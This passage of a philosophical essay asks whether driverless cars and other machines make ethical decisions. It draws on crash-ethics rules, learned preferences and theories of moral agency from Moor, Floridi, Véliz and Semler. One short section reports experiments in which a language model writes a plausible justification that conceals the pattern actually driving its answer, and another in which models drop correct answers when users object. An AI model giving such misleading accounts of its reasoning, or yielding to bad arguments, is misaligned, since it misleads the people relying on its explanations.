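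These rules are difficult to apply to the cyclist example. Minimising total risk could count as general programming to reduce injuries. But when the car compares 0.21 with 0.23, it weighs the cyclist's safety against the passenger's and the pedestrian's, which looks like offsetting. The protection for uninvolved people seems to favour braking, but the commission wrote about victims rather than probabilities, so it is unclear whether a one-in-ten chance of hitting the pedestrian counts as sacrificing him. If any added risk to a bystander counted as sacrifice, a car could hardly ever swerve on a busy street.

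German law later adopted part of this. According to the Library of Congress (2021), Germany's act on autonomous driving requires an accident avoidance system. The act forbids weighting human lives by personal characteristics, but it does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims.

Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, says in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But the car will do something in any case, and even if it brakes every time, it does so because somebody decided in advance that it should.

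Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, defends braking as the default in crash scenarios. Many philosophers have judged it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but none has found an explanation that most of the others accept. Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually stopped believing that a bystander may divert the trolley. Hölzer suggests that policymakers could likewise stop treating redirecting a vehicle as a viable option. A braking default is easy to implement and predict. It could also lead to more deaths because, as Goodall notes, braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone at highway speeds. Another way to avoid explicit trade-offs, reported in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), is to hold automated cars to the social contract that already governs human drivers.

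### Principles learned from human judgements

Engineers can collect people's judgements and train the software to reproduce them, rather than write the principle down themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outcomes, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main software learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly.

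The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which a collision was imminent, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. They gave the software each one as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The software could hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. It could not brake, because the researchers assumed that braking would not be enough.

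A written codebook gave the "utilitarian" action for each scenario, the one that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant moral theories, compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. Their preferences had a weight of 0.7 in the reward used to train the software, and basic safety constraints had the other 0.3.

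This version agreed with the codebook in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the software on a reward they had written themselves, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They report that the version with feedback chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, and conclude that the software learned "human ethics as humans practice it". They also trained a "Kantian" version, which learned its rule reliably, but the right answer was always to hold course. They present this result only as a check that the training process worked.

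The 42.5% score measures agreement with the codebook, so it does not show that the software behaved badly. Software that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly might also have scored low. But the evidence that this software learned them is weak. It sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the codebook's answer in half the scenarios. A general reluctance to swerve would not by itself explain this. The researchers deny that the self-sacrifice is a sign of model failure, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the training curves confirm that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the preferences.

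The comparison between the two percentages is also less clear than it looks. The 90.3% is the peak of a training curve and cannot be a single score on 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe the preferences of only two people, and that they kept no statistics on agreement between the graders who developed the codebook.

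Even a much larger study would not settle whether a car should follow such preferences. The raters were not going to ride in the car. Mbrice and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bonnefon and others, in which people favoured minimising casualties in the abstract but resisted it when they or their families would be at risk. If raters reward self-sacrifice, the passenger bears the harm. Software that uses human feedback also still relies on supplied principles, which come from the raters and from the researchers who selected the raters and gave their preferences a weight of 0.7.

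Tesla trains its cars on how people drive rather than on what they say about accidents. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, describes a single neural network that runs from the cameras to the controls. He uses the term "mini-trolley problems" for choices such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. He argues that training on human driving gives the car values that match people's own.

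Driving data may well teach a car how much people mind puddles, but it records what drivers do, including their bad habits, and near-collisions are a small part of it. Tesla also selects the samples it considers most useful from its fleet, so its judgement influences what the car learns. A network like this may have no separate number for the severity of the cyclist's injury that an outsider could look up and criticise, although Elluswamy says Tesla has built tools for interpreting the network.

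### What is known about cars on the road

Companies have revealed more about how their systems work in general than about what those systems would do when protecting one person endangers another. Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* describes a blog post by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, which said it uses both fast and slow AI components to predict what other road users will do. Waymo called the resulting decisions "demonstrably safe". It also publishes its crash rates alongside human benchmarks. By the end of March 2026, its vehicles had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver.

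Crash rates are good evidence of how often people get hurt, but much weaker evidence of what the software does when it cannot protect everyone, because a fleet could have few crashes under any of the rules above. Hölzer adds that a system can reduce total crashes and still shift danger from its occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have disclosed whether its software weighs a passenger's injury against a stranger's, or what weight it gives each. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company's cars would brake or steer in the cyclist case, or whether they use anything like Ethical Valence Theory or the risk planner.

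The decision in the last second before a crash may not be the most important one. Evans (2025), in *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, urges the field to "stop talking about the trolley problem", because the ethics of these vehicles is not just about critical moments. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, discusses a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026, causing a minor injury. Robotaxi companies often describe such crashes as physically unavoidable, but Koopman argues that this can be unconvincing because a careful human driver responds to the risks of a place before anything goes wrong.

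A lower speed before the cyclist swerved would probably have reduced both the 0.4 probability of hitting him and the 0.5 severity of his injury. The car's speed on such a street depends on how much delay its designers will accept for safety, which they decide well in advance.

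## Whether following supplied principles without reflection is deciding ethically

In the cyclist example, a car that minimises total risk brakes because braking has the lower total. Most people would say that the car "decided" to brake. The word need not mean much, since people also say that a word processor thinks they have misspelt a name. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains this habit using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which people predict what a complicated machine will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it has any. Calling the braking an ethical decision is a stronger claim, and philosophers disagree about how much stronger.

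### Three ways of classifying the car

Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose behaviour has good or bad effects on people, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals or an aircraft system that warns pilots when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about things.

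A driverless car is an ethical impact agent and, if it has automatic emergency braking, an implicit ethical agent. It is not a full ethical agent, and whether it is an explicit one depends on its software. The risk planner that Geisslinger and colleagues designed trades off average risk against inequality of risk, which is at least a crude way of resolving a conflict between principles. But if the same planner never generates a path over the kerb, the car stays off the pavement without weighing anything, just as a cash machine stays within its withdrawal limit. A network trained on human driving might brake for the cyclist at the same moment as the planner without containing any identifiable estimate of harm, so two cars could behave identically and still be different kinds of agent.

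The planner is a minimal example of an explicit agent. It can handle many traffic scenes, but it considers only two ethical factors, injury and who caused the danger. It would score a delay the same way even if the passenger were bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require less of a moral agent. They count something as an agent if it is interactive, meaning its state changes in response to its surroundings; autonomous, meaning it can also change state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning experience can change the rules by which its state changes. They call such an agent a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm. Floridi's later *Artificial agents and their moral nature* describes this as "mind-less morality" and concludes that such a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

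The car is interactive, and it is autonomous in this undemanding sense, since its planner recalculates at every time step whether or not anything in the street has changed. Whether it is adaptable is less clear. A car whose software stays fixed between updates does not change its own rules. The fleet does, if it includes the engineers who retrain the software on the cars' recordings, but that system includes people. Floridi and Sanders accept that the answer varies with the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to describe. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to them, uses the same method to distinguish computers from human moral agents.

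Floridi and Sanders leave responsibility out of their definition of a moral agent, though most accounts include it. A term for machines that do good and harm without anyone directing them may still be useful. But even if the car meets their criteria, it may not make ethical decisions in the sense that people do.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) grades agency more finely, according to what an agent can do. Each kind of agency may be limited to a particular domain, such as traffic.

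| Kind of agency | What it requires | Small child | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Doing so within rules about what is allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Doing so under an authority that can stop the agent or take over | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism of one's actions, and defending or changing them in the light of principles | Not yet | No |

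Nyholm counts the engineers who monitor and update the cars as supervisors, along with anyone in the car who can take over. In the cyclist case, this supervision happens over weeks or months, not in the second when the car brakes. Nyholm also describes the car's agency as collaborative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch acts on her own initiative, but if they ask her to rake the leaves and check how she does it, she is working towards their goal. The car is like the child raking leaves, because other people chose its destination and its safety rules.

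This is the most helpful of the three schemes because it separates following rules, which the car does, from being able to defend them. Principled agency is not necessarily ethical, since a chess program also pursues a goal within rules. The car's rules, unlike the chess program's, concern injuries, but the moral reasons for choosing them belonged to people.

### Effects that a machine does not understand

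Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that has no coin slot. Customers stand in front of it and look at it, and an algorithm determines who gets a cup. Eventually somebody notices that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or gender and no opinion of anybody, but to people its behaviour amounts to discrimination. Evans and colleagues conclude that when a machine acts without being told to, people must build in limits that keep it from doing harm. They take machine ethics to be these limits, not an ethics that the machine itself follows.

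They also make the much stronger claim that machines cannot make ethical decisions at all. Computers manipulate symbols whose meaning comes from programmers and users, so a machine can label an image "cat" without knowing what a cat is. They argue that no one can reduce a concept such as dignity to deductions or to statistics about past situations. Human deliberation draws on history, a lifetime of education, and ideas about what makes a good life.

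The coffee machine example shows that a machine can treat people unfairly without representing fairness in any way. It does not settle whether computation can ever amount to understanding, which is one of the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind. The risk planner is a harder case because it contains a number for the harm to the cyclist, and that number is part of what makes the car brake. The dispute is over whether the number means anything to the planner or only to the engineers.

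Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives a version of the argument that is easier to apply. An observer can judge a car's path by ethical standards, but the path does not reveal whether the car represented the alternatives or identified a dilemma. It could have come from a learned association, a fixed rule or an arbitrary response. The car may therefore "appear to make an ethical choice" without having recognised that there was one to make. To find out, one has to look at what the system represents. Sifakis expresses the knowing violation of a norm like this:

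does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

The system x performs action a while its store of knowledge contains the proposition that a is not permitted. A car fits this description if it detects a red light and goes through anyway because its software gives another goal priority, but not if it runs the light because its camera misread the colour.

Sifakis applies the distinction to a crash that killed a Tesla driver after Autopilot failed to recognise a truck. The failure was a matter of safety, not evidence of an ethical decision by the car, though the crash may still raise ethical questions about the people who designed and deployed the system. This seems right, because if the software never registered the truck, it had no choice to make.

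The argument is weaker against the risk planner, which represents several paths and how each might affect people. But nothing in the planner identifies the comparison as moral. If the engineers replaced severity of injury with litres of fuel, the code would run the same way. Sifakis also points out that an external mechanism blocking a forbidden action doesn't show that the system recognises the prohibition.

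In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) treat machine autonomy as limited and a matter of degree. A hammer has none, a basic satnav has very little, and one that reroutes around an accident has more. They cite the military ethicist George Lucas, who says that a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile can both adapt to unforeseen circumstances but cannot abort a mission on moral grounds. A self-driving car can in a sense refuse a passenger, since its planner will stay behind a group of cyclists however much the passenger wants to hurry, but it cannot object to the limit on risk that keeps it there.

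Etzioni and Etzioni also think that the car has very few ethical decisions left to make. Society has already decided, through the law, that cars must stop at stop signs. Where the law gives no rule, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that would infer the owner's values from her past behaviour and instruct the car accordingly, much as a Nest thermostat learns what temperature a household likes. In the rare emergencies that neither covers, they think the car should choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance should compensate the victims.

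This works well for stop signs and air conditioning. They would also let the owner's values influence how much room a car leaves when it passes a pedestrian, but this works less well because the pedestrian bears the risk. They answer that society leaves to individuals only the choices it has judged not to be significantly harmful. But lawmakers may also leave a choice open because they did not foresee it. Choosing at random is also a policy, and somebody would have to decide in advance that it was fairer than braking.

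### Whether a transparent reason is enough

Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, takes the opposite view. In Narayanan's example, a cyclist suddenly appears in front of a car that is too close to stop, and swerving onto the pavement would almost certainly kill a mother and her child. The car hits the cyclist because it gives more weight to the lives of the mother and child. Narayanan says people may disagree about the outcome but should not doubt that the car made a moral judgement, because its choice was "transparent and reasoned". A car hard-wired never to hit cyclists could not have handled the conflict.

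How much this proves depends on what the reasoning consists of. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over...* (Narayanan, 2019) describes a design that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The main system works out when a car should take control from its human driver. Up to 40 mph, the statement "the speed is low-risk" has a value of 1. This value falls steadily to 0 at 80 mph, while the value of "the speed is high-risk" rises from 0 to 1. At 60 mph, both are 0.5.

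One rule is that taking control is right if the distance to the next vehicle, the position in the lane and the speed are all high-risk. A rule applies only as strongly as its least true condition. If the distance and lane position are fully high-risk but the car is doing 60 mph, which is high-risk only to a degree of 0.5, the rule has a strength of 0.5. A parallel set of rules rates how good or bad taking control would be, given its effect on the driver's autonomy, and a final stage combines the two results.

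Narayanan adapted the design for a dilemma in which a child is crossing the road and an adult is on the pavement. The inputs are the risk of death from continuing straight ahead, the risk of death from swerving, and the age of the pedestrian ahead. Under the rules, swerving is right if it replaces a high risk of death with a low one, and evasive action is good if the pedestrian is young. Narayanan calls these principles uncontroversial, but the German ethics commission had already ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by age.

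The system can also learn rules from data that it generates itself, which Narayanan sees as a way to avoid picking up human prejudices. A simulated drive produced 308 samples, and taking control was labelled the virtuous action in 61 of them. A learning algorithm then found rules that classified every sample correctly. Under these rules, roughly, the car should take over when it is going faster than 66 mph and the other two risks are high. But the samples came from value curves and principles that Narayanan chose for demonstration, so the learned rules largely reproduce what the designer put in.

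Because every step is open to inspection, someone who thinks the age rule is unjust can find it and object, which is an advantage over the coffee machine. But being able to see the reasons does not make them the car's own. An insurer's printed table of payments for workplace injuries can also be transparent and carefully reasoned, yet neither the table nor a clerk who looks up the payment for a lost finger has judged what a finger is worth. Making a moral judgement seems to require the ability to do more with a reason than apply it, such as noticing that it does not hold in a particular case or answering someone who rejects it.

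### People are also taught their principles

Narayanan compares the designers who supply a machine's first principles to adults teaching children to reason morally. If receiving principles from others ruled out making ethical decisions, no person could make them either, because nobody invents their morality from nothing.

Etzioni and Etzioni suggest that people differ from such systems because they modify the values they were raised with as they encounter other groups and cultures. A girl whose parents teach her never to lie, because lies hurt people, may later meet a case in which the truth would hurt someone for no purpose. She can then use her parents' reason to justify an exception to their rule. The risk planner cannot do this. The engineers presumably discount the risk to people who cause danger because it seems unfair for others to suffer for someone's recklessness. That reason does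 not apply to a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. Even if the car could detect the attacker, it would still apply the discount, because the engineers gave it the rule without the reason for it.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes principles that people impose on an AI from "AI's own ethics", which would take more than following supplied principles. The system would have to derive the principles it should follow, intend to do right on the basis of them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Changing in response to rewards is not enough. If simulated training makes a military drone better at sparing medics, the drone has become better at earning rewards without revising a moral view.

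The point about rewards is convincing, but the first requirement is too strong if it means working out one's principles from scratch. A man who was brought up to keep his promises, and has never questioned it, still makes an ethical decision when he keeps one despite serious harm to himself. He may be unable to give up some of his principles, but he can explain what promises are for, recognise an exception, and see when a complaint has merit. A requirement that principles not be "supplied" should therefore exclude those that the system can only apply, wherever they came from.

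### Braking without thinking

A skilled driver who sees a cyclist swerve brakes before she has formed a thought, so she reflects no more than an autonomous car does. Etzioni and Etzioni make a similar point about emergencies, in which people may act on reflex instead of deliberating. If an ethical decision requires reflection at the time, the driver hasn't made one, and reflection doesn't distinguish her from the car in the cases people argue about most.

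Her capacity to reflect has shaped the habit, so it seems more natural to say that her braking expresses a decision than to accept that neither of them decided anything in that second. She learned to watch for cyclists because she thought their safety mattered. If she later concludes that she left too little room, she can drive differently the next day. The capacity is enough only if it has some influence on the action. A startled passenger who accidentally kicks the brake pedal may have the same capacity, but it played no part in the kick.

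The car's habits also change in response to reflection, but the engineers do the reflecting. If List is right that a company can be a moral agent, one could even treat the car as something like a part of the company. The car's braking would then express an ethical decision that the company had made months earlier.

### Judgement and acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons that rely on claims about machines in general. The first is that nobody can codify moral judgement. Philosophers from very different schools agree that applying a moral principle takes sensitivity and imagination. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. If nobody can codify moral judgement, a machine that can only follow a codified procedure will sometimes make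 moral mistakes.

Moor replies to arguments of this kind that even if there is no algorithm for ethics, people manage without one, so engineers could in principle give a robot an equivalent of whatever procedure people use. Robots, like people, can be competent without being perfect. Systems that learn from examples also weaken the argument, since nobody has to write down the rules they acquire, although the attempt by Mbrice and colleagues to teach software people's moral preferences gives little reason for confidence. A car needs good judgement only about traffic, but traffic includes ambulances, fights and children chasing balls. Moor thinks computers' lack of common sense is probably the most serious objection to robot ethics.

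If moral judgement cannot be codified, that mainly means the car will get some cases wrong. It could still be deciding ethically in the cases it gets right. People would not necessarily do better overall, because they make more mistakes of other kinds, such as misjudging a distance or reacting too slowly.

The other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about the moral reasons behind them, and a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of hatred. Many people would object to deploying either soldier, even if their conduct were faultless. This suggests that a person's reasons for killing matter, as well as whom they kill. On the accounts they discuss, acting for a reason involves having certain attitudes, such as believing that a consideration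 favours the action or finding that consideration salient. They do not think a machine can have such attitudes, so they conclude that it cannot act for the right reasons.

They present this as a strong objection that other considerations can outweigh, for instance if the weapons behaved much better than human soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They still allow that it could be the better weapon overall. But it is strange to consider a mine worse in any respect because it was designed to spare children. The sociopath disturbs us partly because he is a person and ought to care, which nobody expects of a mine.

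The argument is weaker still as an objection to driverless cars, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hope that it does not extend to them. A driver who gives way to cyclists only because she fears a fine may not be admirable, but nobody would take away her licence for it. The argument has more force as an account of what an ethical decision is. It challenges Moor's claim that explicit ethical agents act "from ethics" and not merely according to it. The risk planner acts from ethics in a weak sense, because its estimate of the harm to the cyclist helps cause the braking. To act from ethics in the stronger sense that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have in mind, the car would have to take that harm as a reason to brake.

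Moor compares ethics to chess, which a program can play well without consciousness or free will. The comparison is persuasive about competence, but people also assess decisions by the reasons behind them, while the quality of a chess move depends only on its effect on the game.

### Systems that write out their reasoning

A planner that adds up risks does not seem to reflect, but the systems of 2025 and 2026 are harder to judge. Some driving models produce a short explanation in words along with the path they select, and many language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer or act.

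Much of this text is not reflection in the relevant sense, because it doesn't address whether the system's principles are right or whether they suit the case. "Cyclist drifting left, slow down", for example, is reasoning about the road that assumes the car should avoid hitting cyclists.

The text may also not have produced the action. In one kind of experiment, researchers show a language model example questions whose correct answer is always the first option. The model becomes more likely to choose the first option for a new question, and then writes a plausible argument for it without mentioning the pattern. People also sincerely give reasons that did not motivate them, so an inaccurate explanation does not prove that a system cannot reason. But researchers do have to test whether the written reasoning affects the action. For example, they could edit the driving model's text to describe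 the cyclist as a plastic bag. If the car still followed the same path, the text probably had little effect on its driving.

Another case is a language model that developers have trained on a constitution, a document that sets out its principles and may also explain them. A model that has the reason for a rule can point out when that reason does not apply, as the girl did with her parents' rule about lying. The risk planner cannot do this. But the developers also supplied the explanations and trained the model on them, so its agreement is poor evidence that it has assessed them. It would be better evidence if the model found a flaw that its developers had missed and acted differently because of it. Even then, the change would usually last only for that conversation, unless the developers chose to train it into the next version.

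Lu denies that current language models are capable of moral reasoning, arguing that they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token and cannot derive the principles they should follow. The point about tokens fits poorly with Lu's own approach, which defines the three capacities by what a system can do, not how it does it. Language models can argue against a rule they have been given and revise the argument when an inconsistency is pointed out. It is unclear whether this amounts to examining principles that are in any sense their own. A risk planner still does not reflect, but the same claim about a car that runs on a language model would need evidence.

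### Relying on a record and respecting a judgement

Moor separates whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, but she could still reasonably prefer to choose for herself. But Moor thinks a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the people in charge did. People could hand over either decision without treating the robot as a moral authority.

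A passenger can rely on a car as she relies on a lift, because it has worked well for a long time. Respect for someone's judgement is different. If an experienced nurse advises a junior doctor against a treatment, her disagreement is some evidence that he is wrong. He may hold off before he understands why, because he assumes she has seen a reason. He can ask her what it is, and she may change her mind when she hears his.

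Respect of this kind can extend to situations nobody has met before, but extending mere reliance that far is harder to justify. Sifakis observes that a driving test can be enough for a human because people assume she understands traffic rules and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. A machine that passes the same test has shown only that it behaves correctly under the conditions of the test. In simulations, driving systems that handled a difficult scene have failed in an easier version with fewer obstacles.

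A long record of safe driving is therefore a good reason to get into a driverless car on the same kinds of roads. If the car then steers away from the cyclist and towards the kerb, the record is some reason to think that it estimated the distances and speeds correctly, but not that the cyclist's safety should have counted for more than the pedestrian's. Anyone who disputes that weighting has to take it up with the people who set it.

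## Whether an ethical decision requires a stake in the outcome

A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a lawsuit against it, because a stake in the verdict could distort her judgement. By that standard, the car in the cyclist example is well placed to decide. It cannot take a bribe and does not fear hitting the lamp post, whereas a human driver might swerve towards a pedestrian to save herself.

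But the judge is disinterested only in the sense that this case will not affect her. She still has interests of her own. She has been ill, lost money and missed people, and she can imagine what five years in prison would take from a defendant. The car has no stake in the accident because it has no interests at all. The judge therefore shows that someone can decide ethically without a stake in the outcome, and may decide better that way, but not that a being could decide ethically if nothing had ever mattered to it.

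(Even the judge's kind of impartiality depends on the people behind the car. If a manufacturer gave passengers' injuries extra weight because passengers pay the fares, the car would favour them as reliably as a bribed judge.)

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being without feelings cannot be a moral agent at all. The argument can be set out like this:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a being must have felt pain.
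2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand harm and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The claim about understanding and the claim about valuing would each be enough to reach the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both.

Véliz applies the idea of a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, to moral life. "Moral zombies" give to charity and betray others, but they never feel pain, empathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that such creatures are conceivable, but not as moral agents. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain.

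Algorithms resemble moral zombies in some tasks, such as selecting job candidates. Véliz says that for a system that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. That is a fair description of how the risk planner treats values.

Véliz's argument draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. When a person considers an act that would injure somebody, she remembers what an injury feels like and flinches. Véliz also shares the view that nobody can codify morality. For example, a program that tried to prevent suffering by never making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children.

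Some of the examples in *Moral zombies* involve machines that cannot question their goals, but they do not support the claim about feeling. A self-driving car cannot wake up wanting to see the countryside and refuse to take its owner to work, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its killing. But perhaps a machine could question its goals without feeling anything, and perhaps engineers could build one that felt pain but could not choose where it went.

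### Understanding a pain one has never felt

Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, which nobody has. Some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, so someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. The rare people born unable to feel physical pain are probably not counterexamples, since they can still be lonely or afraid.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a being could learn the morally important facts about pain without feeling it. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Humans already rely on knowledge of this kind. Nobody can tell what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. People who have felt only ordinary sadness don't know what depression is like either,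 and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that they do.

Véliz can answer that all these people have felt something, and that this allows them to grasp the rest. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that a being could is partly speculative. But Semler thinks the other side must explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it, and how having felt some pain helps anyone understand morality in general.

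The demand about morality in general is harder to meet. Having had a headache may help someone understand a broken arm, but it does little to help them understand why rigging a raffle is wrong. Still, most of the harm a car can do is physical injury. If understanding any part of morality requires having felt pain, it is probably the part concerned with physical injury, so Véliz's premise is more plausible for cars than for software that allocates school places.

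Semler's argument about valuing relies on an account that defines desire by its role in producing action, not by feeling. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything about the marker. Similarly, an unfeeling agent could want strangers to be well off. If it believed that helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right, it would be acting for a moral reason when it helped. It might even be less selfish than a person, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its desires.

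The man who turns on every radio has a desire in this sense, but he does not value what he is doing. Semler's agent differs from him only because Semler also requires it to treat the stranger's need as a reason to help. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything could do this without feeling some concern. Semler points out that people sometimes follow a moral argument when they feel nothing, or when their feelings oppose it. But those people have cared about things at other times, and their past concern may be why they respond to the argument at all.

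Psychopaths seem to be a useful test of whether moral agency requires feeling. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show no real guilt or sympathy. Véliz agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents, and concludes that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Psychopaths do have some feelings, however, so Véliz has to say that the capacity to feel is necessary but not sufficient. Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

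Semler offers other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but choose to ignore it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or their problem may be poor rational self-control rather than a lack of empathy. Semler distinguishes representing what another person feels from sharing the feeling, and thinks representing it could supply all the information a moral agent needs.

The evidence from psychopaths is inconclusive. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, notes that studies of psychopaths' moral reasoning are few and often conflict. No one knows whether psychopaths believe the moral judgements they report, either.

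### Four capacities and a driving system

Semler argues that moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that a being could have all four without consciousness. This does not mean that any existing machine has them. Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents. A driving system has only a little of what the four capacities require.

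On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. A belief need not feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country without thinking about it. The risk planner has states that play a somewhat similar role, since it represents the cyclist and plans around him. But Semler's thesis argues that the AI systems of its time had no beliefs or desires, partly because attributing them did not help to explain what the systems did. The same may be true of the planner. An engineer who knows how it scored braking and steering learns nothing more from being told that the car wanted to brake. But a complete account of a human driver's brain might also make it redundant to mention what she wanted.

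To have a moral concept, a being must be able to use it accurately and flexibly. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind person cannot fully grasp "red". Semler answers that a blind person with a device for reading light frequencies could still learn that blue calms people, and why. But Semler expects a being with moral concepts to be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones, which a driving system cannot do. Sweden changed a convention when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, but no parliament could make it acceptable to run over cyclists for fun. A driving system's planner may store both rules as constraints, or as penalties of different sizes, without representing that they differ in kind.

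Being responsive to moral reasons requires noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and being able to act differently because of it. Semler imagines a man who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower route that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters, count it against the quick route, and be able to take the slower one.

Semler's thesis compares driverless cars with robot vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum cleaner steers around a person's foot just as it steers around a table leg. A driverless car distinguishes people from other obstacles because its engineers designed it to protect them, but Semler says it is not sensitive to rights violations, injustice or inequality. This claim is slightly too strong for the risk planner, which penalises unequal risk but would miss any other kind of inequality. The planner also changes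 course when its estimates change. But it does not seem to treat an injury as a moral reason, since its code would run the same way if the numbers represented litres of fuel instead of injuries.

Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a new but similar case. The planner cannot follow or give explanations, and it can handle a new case only if its inputs capture how the case differs.

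A car that ran on a language model could at least produce explanations. The thesis expresses doubt that such explanations show understanding, citing a 2023 experiment in which models often abandoned correct answers when users objected with bad arguments. But models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the experiment is poor evidence about a car built around a current model.

### Doing wrong without being to blame

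Semler's thesis also divides moral agents into two types. A "deontic" moral agent can act wrongly, which requires intentional action and moral concepts. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve blame for acting wrongly, which also requires responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. A lion that kills a gazelle is neither type. An older child who punches a classmate may be only a deontic agent, because she acted wrongly but does not yet understand morality well enough to be fully accountable. Semler's other example is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who has a cognitive impairment. He kills animals, and later a person, without meaning to, but knows to some extent that he has done something wrong.

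The argument for separating wrongdoing from responsibility starts from ordinary excuses. If a man steals his coworker's dog because he was coerced, people may not hold him responsible, but the theft was still wrong. Semler infers that there could be beings that act wrongly but are never responsible for it. The example does not prove this, because the man is generally capable of responsibility and the coercion excuses him only this once. Semler replies that it would be strange if an agent needed the more sophisticated capacity for responsibility in order to act wrongly, even when it does not exercise that capacity.

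Véliz rejects any such division, arguing that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. The way people talk about children gives Semler some support. People say a girl was wrong to punch her classmate even if they will never meet her, so they are not just trying to teach her a lesson. One could answer that the girl is partly responsible. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but denies that the ability to act wrongly does.

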